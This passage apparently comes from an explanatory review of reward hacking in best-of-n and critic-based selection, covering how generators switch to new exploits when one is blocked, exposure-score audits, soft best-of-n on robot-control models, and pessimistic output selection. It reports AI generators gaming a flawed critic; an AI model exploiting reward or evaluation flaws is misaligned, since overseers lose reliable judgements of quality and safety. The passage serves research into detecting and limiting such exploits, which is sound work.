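If a developer can't retrain the critic, blocking a known exploit may only lead the generator to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, and each time the generator exploited another pattern instead. Their exposure scores predicted three of the four new exploits, so a developer could use such an audit to block several likely exploits before training.

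Developers can also limit the search by stopping at the number of samples where true quality peaks, but finding that number requires some trustworthy judgements. Another option is soft best-of-n, which picks an output at random but favours high scores, so one overrated output is less likely to be chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this method on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. The method helped only modestly, and no single setting gave both the most tasks completed safely and the fewest safety violations for every type of critic error.

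*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes choosing outputs more pessimistically without changing the critic. A cautious rule that penalises outputs for being unfamiliar will also penalise some good ones, such as the first correct solution to a problem the generator has always failed.
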